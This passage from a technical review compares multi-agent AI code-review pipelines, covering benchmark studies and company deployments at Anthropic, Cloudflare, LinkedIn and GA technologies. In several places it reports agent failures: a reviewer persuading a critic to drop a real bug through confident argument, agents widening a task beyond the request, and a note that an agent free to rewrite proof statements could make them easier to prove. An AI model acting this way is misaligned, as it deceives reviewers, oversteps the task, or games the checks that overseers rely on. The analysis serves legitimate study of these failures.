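| Vote over several separate answers | 40.7% | 2,910 |
| Debate | 47.5% | 17,083 |
| MARS | 48.3% | 7,903 |

MARS matched the accuracy of debate with less than half the tokens. It was five percentage points more accurate than a single answer but used nearly 12 times as many tokens, and the gain could be due to chance because each method answered only 100 questions in each of three runs. The vote over separate answers also had a much smaller token budget than MARS.

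Giving the reviewers contrasting personas, such as conservative and aggressive, lowered accuracy for all five models on GPQA and on a set of school mathematics problems. Aggressive reviewers criticised right answers, and their comments could lead the meta-reviewer to demand a harmful correction. The author agent's model also limited how much review could improve accuracy. With GPT-3.5 as author, stronger reviewers raised GPQA accuracy to at most 39.0%, while every combination with the stronger Mixtral model as author scored at least 41.7%.

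### A reviewer and a critic

Qiu and Gill took a different route in Adversarial Review. Two reviewing agents exchange arguments, but only about the review, and nobody edits the code while they do so:

1. The author agent writes version N of the code.
2. A reviewer reads it and writes a review that ends in approval or a request for changes.
3. A critic reads the same code and the review. It looks for findings that are not real bugs and for bugs that the reviewer missed, then agrees or disagrees.
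4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer responds with a revised review, and the critic judges that one. They can have up to five such exchanges.
5. If the reviewer found no flaws and the critic agreed at once, the pipeline accepts the code.
6. Otherwise the author agent edits the code to follow the agreed review, and the process starts again with version N + 1.

Steps 2 to 4 form the inner loop, and the author agent's edits form the outer loop. Freezing the code ensures that the agreed review describes the version the author agent is about to edit. Under the acceptance rule, even a dispute that ends in approval leads to another round.

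Qiu and Gill ran six designs on 105 LiveCodeBench problems, 57 of them hard, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as every agent.

| Design | Agents | Problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author alone | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| Author criticises and revises its own code | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 of 57 |
| Two blind reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 of 57 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 of 57 |
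| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 of 57 |

One passage in the paper gives figures of 85% and 43 hard problems for MARS, which differ from the table, but the gains stated there match it.

The percentages correspond to 91 problems solved by Adversarial Review, 86 by MARS and 81 by the design with one reviewer. The five-problem lead over MARS is weak evidence that Adversarial Review is better. Even if it solved every problem that MARS solved, the difference would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). The ten-problem lead over a single reviewer is stronger evidence, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of the critic from the benefit of extra edits. The designs with one or two reviewers allowed one edit and MARS allowed two, whereas Adversarial Review repeats its cycle until a version passes at the first attempt.

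### False consensus

Qiu and Gill tested only the inner loop on SWE-PRBench, because the benchmark scores the review and nobody edits the code. The original protocol ranked last across 100 pull requests.

| Design | F1 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.495 |
| Two blind reviewers | 0.503 |
| MARS | 0.501 |
| Adversarial Review, original | 0.457 |
| Adversarial Review, revised prompts | 0.533 |

In one failure, the reviewer approved the change, but the critic raised a concern that Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand as a real bug. The reviewer replied with a confident argument about the file in general and cited no code. The critic gave in, so the final review left the bug out. MARS caught the same bug and scored 0.667 on that pull request, while Adversarial Review scored 0.286. Reviewers in MARS can't talk one another out of a finding, although the meta-reviewer can still drop one.

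In another failure, the reviewer and critic agreed on too much. The reviewer reported one real bug and two or three tentative concerns. The critic accepted them all and added a speculative one. The judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

Qiu and Gill call this false consensus, meaning that the agents agree on something the evidence doesn't support. The two agents echo each other, which is hard to spot from outside because the record includes a second agent's check of the review. The paper describes one case of each kind but doesn't count how often each occurs, so we don't know how much each contributed to the low score.

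The revised protocol replaces the critic's choice between "agree" and "disagree" with three verdicts, and the reviewer's duty depends on which one it receives:

- The critic agrees, and the reviewer keeps every finding as written.
- The critic cites code that contradicts a finding, and the reviewer corrects or drops it.
- The critic doubts a finding but has no code to cite. The reviewer must then cite code that confirms the bug and keep the finding, or cite code that refutes it and drop the finding.

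An agent can no longer settle a dispute just by sounding confident. F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the best score in the comparison, though the two agents and the connection between them stayed the same.

The requirement for evidence may not explain the whole gain, because the new prompt also differs in other ways. Under it, the reviewer must add any missed bug that the critic names, whatever the critic's verdict. That rule alone would have saved the finding in the first case, but it could also let in false findings. Qiu and Gill also wrote the new prompts after studying failures on this benchmark, then tested them on the same 100 pull requests. The other designs had no second attempt, so a fair test would need new pull requests.

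The requirement to cite code is also hard to meet for bugs that depend on something outside the change. In the payment example, whether a repeated request charges the customer twice depends partly on how the card processor behaves. The critic could be right, yet neither agent could find a line in the diff that proves or refutes the concern. The protocol does not cover this case. A pipeline could pass such findings to a person or to an agent that can run a test.

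### Repairing real repositories

For SWE-bench Verified, Qiu and Gill wrote each protocol as text instructions that Claude Code followed by itself. Adversarial Review solved 376 of the 500 issues (75.2%), MARS solved 363 (72.6%), and Claude Code without a review protocol solved 358 (71.6%).

These results don't test the three-way verdict, because the run used the original critic with two verdicts. In this run, Adversarial Review also had a planning step that MARS lacked. Before writing any code, the author agent had to write down the root cause, its proposed fix and the alternatives, and the reviewer and critic then examined that plan. The lead over MARS may come from planning as much as from the critic.

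Adversarial Review also used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the unreviewed agent. Qiu and Gill defend this by noting that no tested method scored higher with fewer tokens, but that is true of any method with the highest score. Giving the unreviewed agent the same number of tokens for further attempts or more thinking would have made the comparison more informative.

Two issues show how the critic can help or harm. In the plotting library Matplotlib, clearing an axis also erased the settings that kept some labels hidden. MARS and the unreviewed agent restored the settings afterwards, in patches of 50 and 45 lines, and both failed the hidden tests. The reviewer in Adversarial Review made the same mistake, but the critic objected. The final patch, about 20 lines long, stopped the settings from being erased and passed the tests.

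The other issue was a request for a new option when writing tables in the astronomy library Astropy. The unreviewed agent added it in 24 lines and passed. Under Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked during planning what would happen if a user called the reading function separately. The critic didn't object that this was outside the request, so the author agent changed the reading code too, and the patch failed. A reviewer's question can therefore widen a task even when it reports no bug, and a critic that checks only whether concerns are plausible won't prevent this.

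### Model judges and human answer keys

The SWE-PRBench results depend on GPT-5.2 as the judge and human comments as the answer key. To check the judge, Kumar relabelled 30 of its decisions under the same rules, without seeing its labels. The two sets of labels matched in 83.3% of cases (kappa 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). With so few decisions, the true rate could be from about 65% to 94%. A second judge model agreed with the first on 78.7% of 127 comments (kappa 0.616). The revised Adversarial Review beats a single reviewer by only 0.038 in F1, and a different judge might shrink or reverse that lead.

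Scores from different papers may not be comparable even on the same benchmark. To reach Qiu and Gill's F1 of 0.495, a reviewer must find at least 33% of the human reviewers' issues, even if all its comments match, but none of the eight models that Kumar tested found more than 31%. Qiu and Gill used a model that Kumar didn't test, which could explain the difference, but they may also have counted matches more generously.

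A judge model's agreement with people also depends on what it is asked to judge. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which introduces the benchmark MCR-Bench, compared three judge models with people. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.67 to 0.73 when the judges decided whether a comment identified a particular known defect, but 0.55 to 0.60 when they scored the comment's general quality.

Even with a perfect judge, an agent would get no credit for finding a problem that is missing from the answer key. If the people who reviewed the payment change had commented only on a variable name, an agent that reported the double charge would score nothing for it. Kumar's labels partly account for this with a "plausible" category for correct comments that no human made, but these comments still don't count as issues found.

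*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) used tests instead of a judge. For each suitable human comment, a model wrote a test that failed on the original change and passed on the repaired code. A coding agent then revised the change using only a review tool's comments, and the tool earned credit if the revision passed. The score therefore depends partly on whether the coding agent acts on the comments.

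Four review tools each passed between 20.1% and 32.1% of the 234 tests, and together they passed 41.5%. The human reviewers' listed score of 100% doesn't measure human ability, because the researchers kept only human comments that had already led the coding agent to a passing revision. Two annotators examined 92 of the tools' comments and judged 84% useful, so the tools' low scores don't show that their comments were poor.

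Some tests were also narrower than the problem they were meant to check. In one project, both a human reviewer and Claude Code warned that a database field could be too short for its contents. The human asked for a field type with no limit, while Claude Code suggested a higher limit, and the test accepted only the human's fix. Like this test, about 82% of the tests inspect the source text instead of running the code. On the 42 that do run it, Claude Code and Codex both passed 38.1%, although Claude Code wrote 1,336 comments across the benchmark and Codex wrote 324. The benchmark doesn't penalise extra comments, so it rewards recall without measuring the time people spend reading the comments.

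### Specialist reviewers

Many pipelines assign each reviewer a different class of fault. In *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (Rajan, 2025), four checkers, for correctness, security, performance and style, together reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with an average of 32.8% for a single checker. The abstract gives the gain as 39.7 percentage points.

On the same 29 handwritten samples, however, all four checkers together scored 72.4% (21 of 29), lower than the correctness checker alone at 75.9% (22) and the correctness and performance checkers together at 79.3% (23). The large gain over the average single checker appeared only because that average included three checkers that scored between 17% and 21%.

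Of the 99 samples in the full set, 71 were faulty, so a program that called everything faulty would have been right 71.7% of the time. The team was right 68.7% of the time and rejected half of the correct samples. The checkers were sets of fixed rules, such as patterns for unsafe commands and limits on nesting, so the results provide little evidence about language-model reviewers.

*Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) tested specialists that use language models on 100 vulnerable Python samples and 102 fixed ones. The team flagged a sample if any member did. Adding the other specialists to the security agent raised the share of vulnerable samples flagged from 65.7% to 82.7%. But the full team also flagged 85.0% of the fixed samples, so a warning from it gave no reason to think the code was vulnerable.

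The team kept every member's false alarms, as any union of findings does. Merging complete reviews may work better. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), a model combined up to ten separate reviews of the same change, written by one model or several, and F1 rose, mostly through higher recall. A general reviewer misses different problems on each run, so repeating the review can catch more of them, and the merging step can drop weak findings.

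### Removing the verifier or the aggregator

An ablation removes one component from a complete system and measures the loss. Several studies in 2026 removed the part that checks the others' work, though mostly outside code review:

| System and task | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ReCodeAgent, translating programs between languages | No validator | Test validation fell by 30.3% |
| OS-Themis, judging whether agents completed tasks on a screen | No verifier | Accuracy fell by 6.1% and precision by 15.6% |
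| FactReview, reviewing scientific papers | No running of the papers' code | Claims wrongly marked as supported rose from 6.5% to 8.0% |
| FactReview | A model sets the final status of each claim instead of fixed rules | Wrongly supported claims rose from 6.8% to 12.4%, and recall of issues fell from 76.4% to 71.3% |

Removing the checking step hurt performance in every case, but the size of the loss depends on what else was removed with it. In *ReCodeAgent* (2026), the validator runs tests and diagnoses the failures. Without it, the translating agent had to translate and validate in one context window, and it took more steps. The 30.3% therefore reflects the combined value of the tests, the diagnosis and the separate context. In *OS-Themis* (2026), the larger loss was in precision, as expected when nothing filters out false approvals.

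*FactReview* (2026) comes closest to testing an aggregator. Its earlier stages collect evidence about each claim in a paper, and fixed rules then turn that evidence into a status. Using a language model for this last step made the result worse on both measures, and false support did more damage than skipping execution. Ordinary code may be safer when an aggregator's job is to apply a stated rule, but merging differently worded findings about the same bug still requires judgement about meaning.

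### A separate critic or more self-checking

An ablation doesn't show whether the same effort would have helped more elsewhere. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to a coding agent and measured the cost of each. The comparison used seven coding models on about 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and about 30 from Terminal-Bench, a set of automatically graded command-line tasks. Without added checks, the agents solved 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks.

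| Added check | Gain on Terminal-Bench (points) | Gain on SWE-bench (points) | Cost relative to no added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start to verify the work | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| Reminders during the work | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 |
| Gate that rejects the agent's claim to be finished and sends it back to check | 2.1 to 6.0 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 |
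| Separate critic, followed by a revision | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

Each range covers the variants of one kind of check, averaged over the seven models. The critic gave the largest gains on Terminal-Bench and roughly matched the gate on SWE-bench for much less money. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a fairly cheap model, working in a fresh context where it could access and run the files. The comparison therefore changes the context and usually the model along with the role, so the advantage can't be attributed to role separation alone.

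The successful cases suggest that running the code mattered. In one task, the author agent converted a COBOL program into Python, and the result passed the agent's own checks on valid and invalid transactions. The critic then tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign where COBOL's unsigned field had none. The author agent reproduced the difference and fixed it, and the program passed. Such a report is hard to dismiss with a confident argument because the author agent can reproduce the failure.

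The researchers also compared repeated review with parallel review on Terminal-Bench. One critic and one round gave a score of 62.7%. Two rounds raised it to 65.6%, and four rounds to 66.1%. Two independent critics gave 64.4%, and four gave 65.8% at 19% lower total cost than four rounds. The pipeline merged the four critics' findings before a single revision. Most of the benefit came from the second round or critic. Qiu and Gill's second blind reviewer added nothing on LiveCodeBench, perhaps because their reviewers there received only text and could not run the program.

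These gains may be somewhat overstated. The researchers adjusted the SWE-bench tasks after seeing how the unassisted agents performed, partly to include tasks with room for improvement. If the same runs then served as the baseline, some tasks would look hard only because the agents had been unlucky, and scores on those tasks would rise on a second attempt with any design. With about 30 tasks on each benchmark, a few such tasks could move an average by several points.

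Costs also vary widely with which models are paired and what the reviewer does. According to LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026), having Codex rewrite Claude's contest solutions more than doubled the cost and nearly tripled the time. The critics in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, by contrast, could only return findings, not modify the code.

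## Reports from companies that run review pipelines

Some companies now run review pipelines on tens of thousands of live changes a month, far more than any benchmark contains. Their reports show how well routing rules work in daily use and what they cost. But live changes come with no list of known defects to check reviews against, and companies rarely send comparable changes through two different pipelines, so most of the reported improvements could have other causes.

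### The Claude Code team

Claude writes about 90% of the code in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes the route of a typical change:

1. Before the pull request, Claude runs the tests, the build and the style checks, and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context.
2. On the pull request, automatic checks run on several platforms. Any failure blocks the merge.
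3. Several agents search for bugs in parallel, verifiers vote on each finding, and the pipeline ranks the survivors by severity.
4. A separate security review examines the same change. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. A classifier reads the change and decides whether it needs zero, one or two human approvers.
6. A merge queue applies the change to the latest version of the code and runs the checks again.
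7. The change ships behind a flag, a switch that can turn it off. Anthropic's employees use it before the public does, and the public release is gradual.

Some parts of the code always need human review, whatever the classifier's result. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) lists billing, the automatic updater and the files that configure the checks, and adds that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. If the retry code in the payment example counted as billing, a person would have to review the change even if every agent had approved it.

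From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts could still have risen. For example, if merges rose from 1,000 to 2,000 and reverts from 50 to 60, the share reverted would fall from 5% to 3%.

The review pipeline is only one possible cause of the lower share. The team also put a lot of work into making mistakes easy to undo, and some of those measures reduce reverts. An engineer who turns off a flag or ships a quick repair doesn't have to revert anything, even though the bug got through review. The merge queue catches changes that work separately but fail together. Gradual release limits how many people run into a bug, which makes a revert less urgent.

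The model also changed. In an interview published by software developer and blogger Willison in July 2026, a member of the Claude Code team calls the new Fable model a "step change improvement" that can often build a feature in one attempt. Better first drafts or a larger proportion of small, routine changes would lower the revert rate under any review system. The figures are still evidence against the worry that having machines do most of the reading would cause a surge in reverts. The team could measure what a single layer contributes by letting a random half of low-risk changes skip it.

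The loop between author and reviewer also caused problems. In October, the software news site InfoQ reported in *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) that one pull request went through more than fifty review rounds overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

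A loop that ends only with a clean review can run for a long time even if each review is reasonable. If every new version has a chance p of getting at least one finding, real or false, the loop takes 1/(1 − p) reviews on average, which is 5 at p = 80% and 50 at p = 98%. A reviewer that also reports old bugs in the surrounding code keeps p high.

According to paddo, the team also turns each past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the score rises. This compares two versions of the reviewer on known failures, but it can't cover faults that nobody has discovered. A reviewer that reported everything would also do well unless the score counted false alarms.

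### Anthropic's Code Review and Claude Ship

Anthropic sells a related reviewer called Code Review. Each of its agents looks for a different class of issue, and a verification step checks the candidate issues they find against how the code behaves. The pipeline then merges duplicates, ranks the findings and posts them on the relevant lines. It labels each finding as important, a minor "nit", or a bug that existed before the change.

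Unlike the Claude Code team's pipeline, Code Review doesn't block merges by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, a review that fails or times out doesn't block a merge either. Customers who install Code Review therefore have no reason to expect the same revert figures as the team.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the launch announcement from March, gives figures from the company's own use:

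| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pull requests with substantive review comments, before → after | 16% → 54% |
| Changes of more than 1,000 lines with findings | 84% (7.5 findings on average) |
| Changes of fewer than 50 lines with findings | 31% (0.5 findings on average) |
| Findings that engineers marked as incorrect | under 1% |
| Average time per review | about 20 minutes |
| Average cost per review | $15–25 |

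The share of changes that get comments rose from 16% to 54%, but that doesn't show that fewer bugs reach users. The tool's own comments probably count toward this share, in which case a tool that commented on every change would score 100%.

The figure of under 1% counts only the findings that engineers marked incorrect, so the actual error rate could be higher. If 20% of findings were wrong and engineers marked one in 25 of those, the figure would be 0.8%. In the current product, engineers can also dismiss a finding by closing its thread without rating it.

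In one case, Code Review marked a one-line change to a live service as critical. The change looked routine but would have broken the service's login checks, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it alone. In another case, while reviewing a change to the storage software TrueNAS, Code Review reported an older bug in adjacent code that was silently erasing stored encryption keys. Checking old code can therefore be valuable, though it can also prolong a review.

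In November, Anthropic added agents that act on findings. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, describes Claude Ship, which combines Code Review with two agents still in beta, one that looks after open pull requests and one that approves them. A developer can start the process by typing a single command:

1. Claude commits the pending work and opens a pull request.
2. A review runs, unless Code Review has already covered that version.
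3. Claude fixes the findings that it judges to be valid.
4. For up to seven days, it works on failed checks, conflicts with other changes and new review comments. It stops earlier if someone merges or closes the pull request.

The command runs in the developer's own session, which is often the one that wrote the code. The review runs in a separate context, but the developer's session then decides which findings are valid. This reintroduces some of the bias that Khullar and colleagues found in agents judging their own recent code, and the session can still reject a true finding. Osmani gives no figures for how often Claude rejects a finding or how often those rejections are correct.

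Claude Ship also restricts whose comments reach the author agent. By default, it reads only comments from the developer, people with permission to change the code, and Anthropic's reviewer. A developer can add another bot by name, and Claude then treats that bot's comments as claims to check against the code. The command doesn't commit pending edits to files that set rules for agents, so a person has to commit any change to the reviewer's instructions.

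### Cloudflare's coordinator

Cloudflare built its own system for everyday code review, separate from its pipeline for security vulnerabilities. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) gives this route:

1. A program removes files that seldom need review, such as dependency lists and most generated code.
2. It assigns the change to one of three tiers according to its size and whether it touches security-sensitive files.
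3. A coordinating agent starts the reviewers for that tier. The top tier has up to seven specialists, covering areas such as security, performance, code quality and documentation.
4. Each specialist returns findings marked as critical, warning or suggestion.
5. The coordinator keeps one copy of each duplicate and drops findings that look speculative or false. If it isn't sure, it reads the code.
6. It posts a single comment and then approves the change, withdraws an earlier approval or blocks the merge.

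One specialist checks changes against the company's written engineering rules. Cloudflare explains in a later post that the specialist starts from short statements of the rules and loads a full document only when it needs more context.

At Cloudflare, a critical finding blocks the merge. The coordinator withdraws its approval if several warnings together suggest a risk, but not for one warning in an otherwise clean change. The company reserves "critical" for faults that will cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit, and uses "warning" for a measurable regression or a concrete risk. A double charge fits "warning" better. The coordinator would therefore approve the change with a comment unless it judged the bug to be a risk to production safety, and the bug could reach the shop.

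Cloudflare also gives specialists a list of things not to report, which it found more useful than telling them what to look for. The security reviewer's list includes theoretical risks that need unlikely preconditions. Such lists reduce noise, but a reviewer might dismiss a lost reply from a card processor as a theoretical risk and not report it.

When an engineer pushes a new version, the coordinator receives its previous comment and the status of each finding. It closes fixed findings and repeats the rest. If the engineer replies "won't fix" or "acknowledged", it treats the finding as resolved. If the engineer disagrees, the coordinator reads the argument and either concedes or argues back. This exchange carries the same risk of false consensus as the one between Qiu and Gill's reviewer and critic.

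In the 30 days to 9 April 2026, the system ran 131,246 reviews on 48,095 changes. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds. The average review cost $1.19, or about $3.25 per change, because most changes were reviewed more than once. That is far cheaper than Anthropic's product, but the two companies reviewed different code, and neither reports how many bugs its reviewer missed.

People can force an approval by commenting "break glass". They did so 288 times, on 0.6% of changes, which is the figure Cloudflare is proudest of. The share of blocked changes that people overrode would be more informative. If the system had blocked 2% of changes and every override answered a block, people would have overridden 30% of the blocks. The figure is low partly because the system leans toward approval and accepts "won't fix" as an answer.

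| Specialist | Findings | Critical findings | Share critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 74,898 | 6,460 | 8.6% |
| Documentation | 26,432 | 155 | 0.6% |
| Performance | 14,615 | 65 | 0.4% |
| Security | 11,985 | 484 | 4.0% |
| Engineering rules | 9,654 | 224 | 2.3% |
| Instructions for AI agents | 6,878 | 18 | 0.3% |
| Release | 745 | 19 | 2.6% |

Cloudflare writes that the security reviewer has the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but by the company's own counts the code-quality reviewer's share is twice as high. The counts may include the same bug several times, because the coordinator has to repeat an unfixed finding in every later review. The counts measure how the work divides among the specialists, but not how many findings were correct.

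### Deciding which changes need more review

Cloudflare's tiers depend mainly on the size of the change. A change of up to ten lines gets one general reviewer and a cheaper coordinator, at an average cost of $0.20. A change of more than 100 lines, or one that touches a security-sensitive file, gets the full team for $1.68. The retry in the payment example might take fewer than ten lines. If so, one general reviewer and the coordinator would be the only AI reviewers to see it, unless its file path looked security-related.

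*Review is the bottleneck now*, from the backup software company Rewind, argues that a change's risk has almost nothing to do with its length. Its example is a twelve-line change that adds an index to a database table of fifty million rows, which can lock the table and take the service down. At Rewind, AI reviewers produce the findings, and a small piece of ordinary code turns them into a decision. People went through each codebase and listed the paths where the system may never approve a change alone. Although Rewind doesn't use size as the main measure of risk, it also requires a person to read any change above a set size.

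Cloudflare uses its tiers to save computation, whereas the Claude Code team and Rewind use theirs to save people's time. A mistake is more serious when the aim is to save people's time, because a change wrongly put in the lowest tier may merge without a person reading it. The Claude Code team tracks approvals per change, human comments and time spent waiting for a person, and watches revert and incident rates for signs that it has cut human review too far. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes the intended division of labour, in which Claude handles style, bugs and tests, and people review changes that need subject expertise.

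Reverts and incidents are slow to show whether the classifier sends risky changes to the lowest tier. A company could find out sooner by having people review a random sample of the changes that needed no approver.

### LinkedIn's independent reviewers

LinkedIn divides the work differently. It gives the same change to several reviewers built on different models, where Cloudflare gives each specialist its own area. InfoQ's *AI Code Review at Scale* (2026) describes what happens to their findings:

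1. Several AI reviewers examine the change independently.
2. If more than one reports the same issue, the platform treats the agreement as strong evidence.
3. A finding from only one reviewer goes to a separate verification step.
4. A filter removes suggestions that are cosmetic, irrelevant, already dealt with or at odds with the codebase's conventions.
5. The platform posts what remains, if possible before a human reviewer starts.

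In the payment example, this route would send reviewer C's lone report of the double charge to verification. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The rule would be safer if findings that several reviewers support also had to pass verification. InfoQ doesn't mention severity levels or any power to block merges.

To measure uptake, LinkedIn compared 5,230 review comments from 1,727 pull requests with the code that its engineers finally merged. It could judge 90.1% of the comments with high confidence. Engineers had accepted 63.9% of the suggestions overall, but the rate varied by type:

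| Type of suggestion | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Concurrency bugs | 100% |
| Logic errors | 80% |
| Bug fixes | 58.1% |
| Refactoring | 43.5% |
| Security fixes | 40.6% |

Comparing comments with the merged code is better than counting ratings, because it doesn't treat silence as agreement. But a match doesn't show that the comment caused the change. The code's author might have noticed the bug anyway, or a human reviewer might have asked for the same fix. LinkedIn could estimate how often this happens by withholding a random sample of comments and checking whether the merged code still contains the fixes.

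Acceptance rates also don't measure missed bugs. Cloudflare says its reviewers regularly struggle to find subtle concurrency bugs, which depend on the exact timing of events. LinkedIn's 100% acceptance rate doesn't contradict this, because a reviewer can be right about every concurrency bug it reports and still miss most such bugs. The low rate for security fixes is harder to interpret, because engineers may have rejected false alarms or put off fixing real problems.

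### Kleene's record of withdrawn findings

Every pipeline so far discards findings before developers see them, but the reports seldom show how many. GA technologies, a Japanese company, keeps a record. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, analysed 65 days of its system Kleene, which developers run on their own changes before opening a pull request:

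1. An orchestrating agent starts three types of reviewer, none of which receives its conversation history. One works from the source code alone, one consults outside sources, and one applies rules drawn from earlier human reviews.
2. Each reviewer writes every possible finding to a file as soon as it has one.
3. The reviewer then asks three questions. Could the issue cause a fault in production or future maintenance work? Does it affect others who write the same pattern? Would the grounds persuade the developer?
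4. Unless all three answers are yes, the reviewer withdraws the finding. Kleene records it but never shows it.
5. The orchestrator merges duplicates and shortens the text, but keeps a separate record of each original finding.
6. The developer decides what to do with each comment, or in automatic mode Kleene makes the repair itself.

The reviewers produced 13,287 possible findings, and Kleene forwarded 7,697 of them. The other 42% never reached a developer. Among findings that cited one of the rules, just over half never did.

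These counts don't show whether the reviewers were right to withdraw the findings. The third question is a particular concern because it tests whether an argument is persuasive rather than true. A reviewer that suspected a double charge but couldn't show how the processor behaves might answer no and drop the finding. Because the company keeps a record of withdrawn findings, it could test a sample of them, which would be impossible if the pipeline deleted them.

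The record is also a reason to distrust simple usage counts. Asada and colleagues read 79 comments that cited 12 of the rules, in addition to those they had chosen as examples, and 45 of the 79 asked for no change. In 27 of those 45, the reviewer said that the rule applied but that the problem could wait or the code already met the rule's aim. If a dashboard counted how often reviewers cited a rule, all of these comments would count in the rule's favor.

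About 21% of the rule-based findings that Kleene passed on (190 of 885) led to a recorded code change. This isn't comparable with LinkedIn's 63.9% because Kleene's users were looking at their own unfinished work, some never recorded a decision, and 51 of the 190 changes came from automatic mode, where no developer made a decision.

Kleene chooses which human comments to turn into rules by hiding a past comment and having a model review the same change up to three times. It keeps the comment only if the model never makes the same point. The model missed the point in 627 of 974 recorded tests, or 64%. This isn't a general miss rate, because the tests used several models and earlier stages had already selected comments that seemed worth keeping. The result still suggests that much of what human reviewers contribute is knowledge of their own organisation, which both Kleene and LinkedIn try to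 supply through written rules.

Asada and colleagues also ran a small controlled experiment with 20 code changes that they built around five of the rules. They gave a reviewer either no extra knowledge, the original human discussion, or the rule. The correct response was to report a problem in ten of the changes and not to ask for a particular revision in the other ten.

| Extra knowledge | Problems reported | Unwarranted changes requested |
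|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Original discussion | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Rule | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Relevant knowledge greatly improved detection, but it didn't help the reviewer recognize when not to comment. The difference between the discussion and the rule could be due to chance.

### One model family throughout

The main objection to the Claude Code team's pipeline, which paddo raises, is that the bug hunters, voters and security reviewers are all Claude and may share blind spots.

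To see what a different model would add, paddo searched five weeks of logs and found 51 cases in which a model from another company had reviewed a change after Claude. In 45 of them, the other model found at least one bug that Claude confirmed, and in 29 at least one of the confirmed bugs was serious. In a bug similar to the payment example, the program counted a refund twice after the payment service Stripe timed out, and two outside models found this independently. About a quarter of the outside models' findings were wrong.

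These numbers are rough, by paddo's account. One pull request supplied 12 of the 29 serious cases, Claude had reviewed at medium effort, and some changes had new code before the second review. There was also no control group, and a second review by Claude would have found some of the bugs too. The experiments on different models suggest that reviewer quality explains much of the gain from switching. Running Claude again on the same 51 changes would show how much of the gain came from the other model.

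According to paddo, the team's post on code review never mentions a different model, so it gives no reason for using only Claude. The team's closest answer is to rely on evidence that can be run. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends property tests, in which a developer or agent states something that must always hold and a program generates thousands of inputs to try to break it, because these inputs don't share the bias of the agent that wrote the code. One suggested property is that retrying an action has the same effect as doing it once. Testing the payment function for this property with a simulated processor would expose the double charge, whichever model had written or reviewed the code. Someone still has to think of the property, and if that is always Claude, part of the blind spot remains.

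Osmani also reports that a separate grader raised task success by up to 10 percentage points in an internal test on generating structured files, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. That result supports checking work separately, but it isn't evidence about mixing models.

LinkedIn, where engineers open tens of thousands of pull requests a week, combines independent review agents that use several models. Chen (2026), an engineer there, says the purpose is to avoid shared blind spots. LinkedIn's published acceptance rates don't compare the mixed team with a single-model one, so they can't show whether using several models worked.

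Cloudflare also uses models from several makers, but mainly for cost and reliability. It reserves the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI for the coordinator, uses mid-priced ones for specialists with more demanding tasks, and uses Kimi K2.5, which it runs on its own servers, for text-heavy tasks such as documentation. If a model is overloaded, the system switches to an older one from the same family. Each specialist covers a different area, so this arrangement doesn't ensure that two different models check for the same kind of bug.

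### A proof checker as the gate

In November 2026, Anthropic ran 1,000 agents on a single model, and their shared blind spots could not get a false result accepted. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how the agents wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. They wrote it in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. One agent led and 999 helped:

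1. The lead divided 60 statements, the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, into smaller tasks.
2. Helpers claimed tasks in a shared database, where they also left notes for one another.
3. Each helper wrote its proof on a separate machine and checked it with Lean.
4. It submitted the proof to the shared main version, where a grader checked it.
5. The agents logged finished work in the database, so that others could build on it.

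A mistaken note in the database could spread and waste hundreds of agents' time, but it couldn't make an invalid proof pass, because Lean's result doesn't depend on how many agents believe a step or how confidently they explain it. The author agent also learns from a failed check that the work isn't finished, so nobody has to persuade it.

The researchers had supplied the 60 statements and the definitions behind them. This matters because a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written, and an agent that could rewrite a statement might make it easier to prove. Software teams seldom have anything so complete to check against. The nearest equivalent is a test suite, which can have gaps, as in the payment example.

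The database solved the separate problem of coordinating the agents. In Anthropic's first attempts at this proof, agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The company fixed this with a specialised platform that recorded which statements depended on which, and published a complete proof in September. The November run used an ordinary database instead, and no researcher directed the work.

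| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
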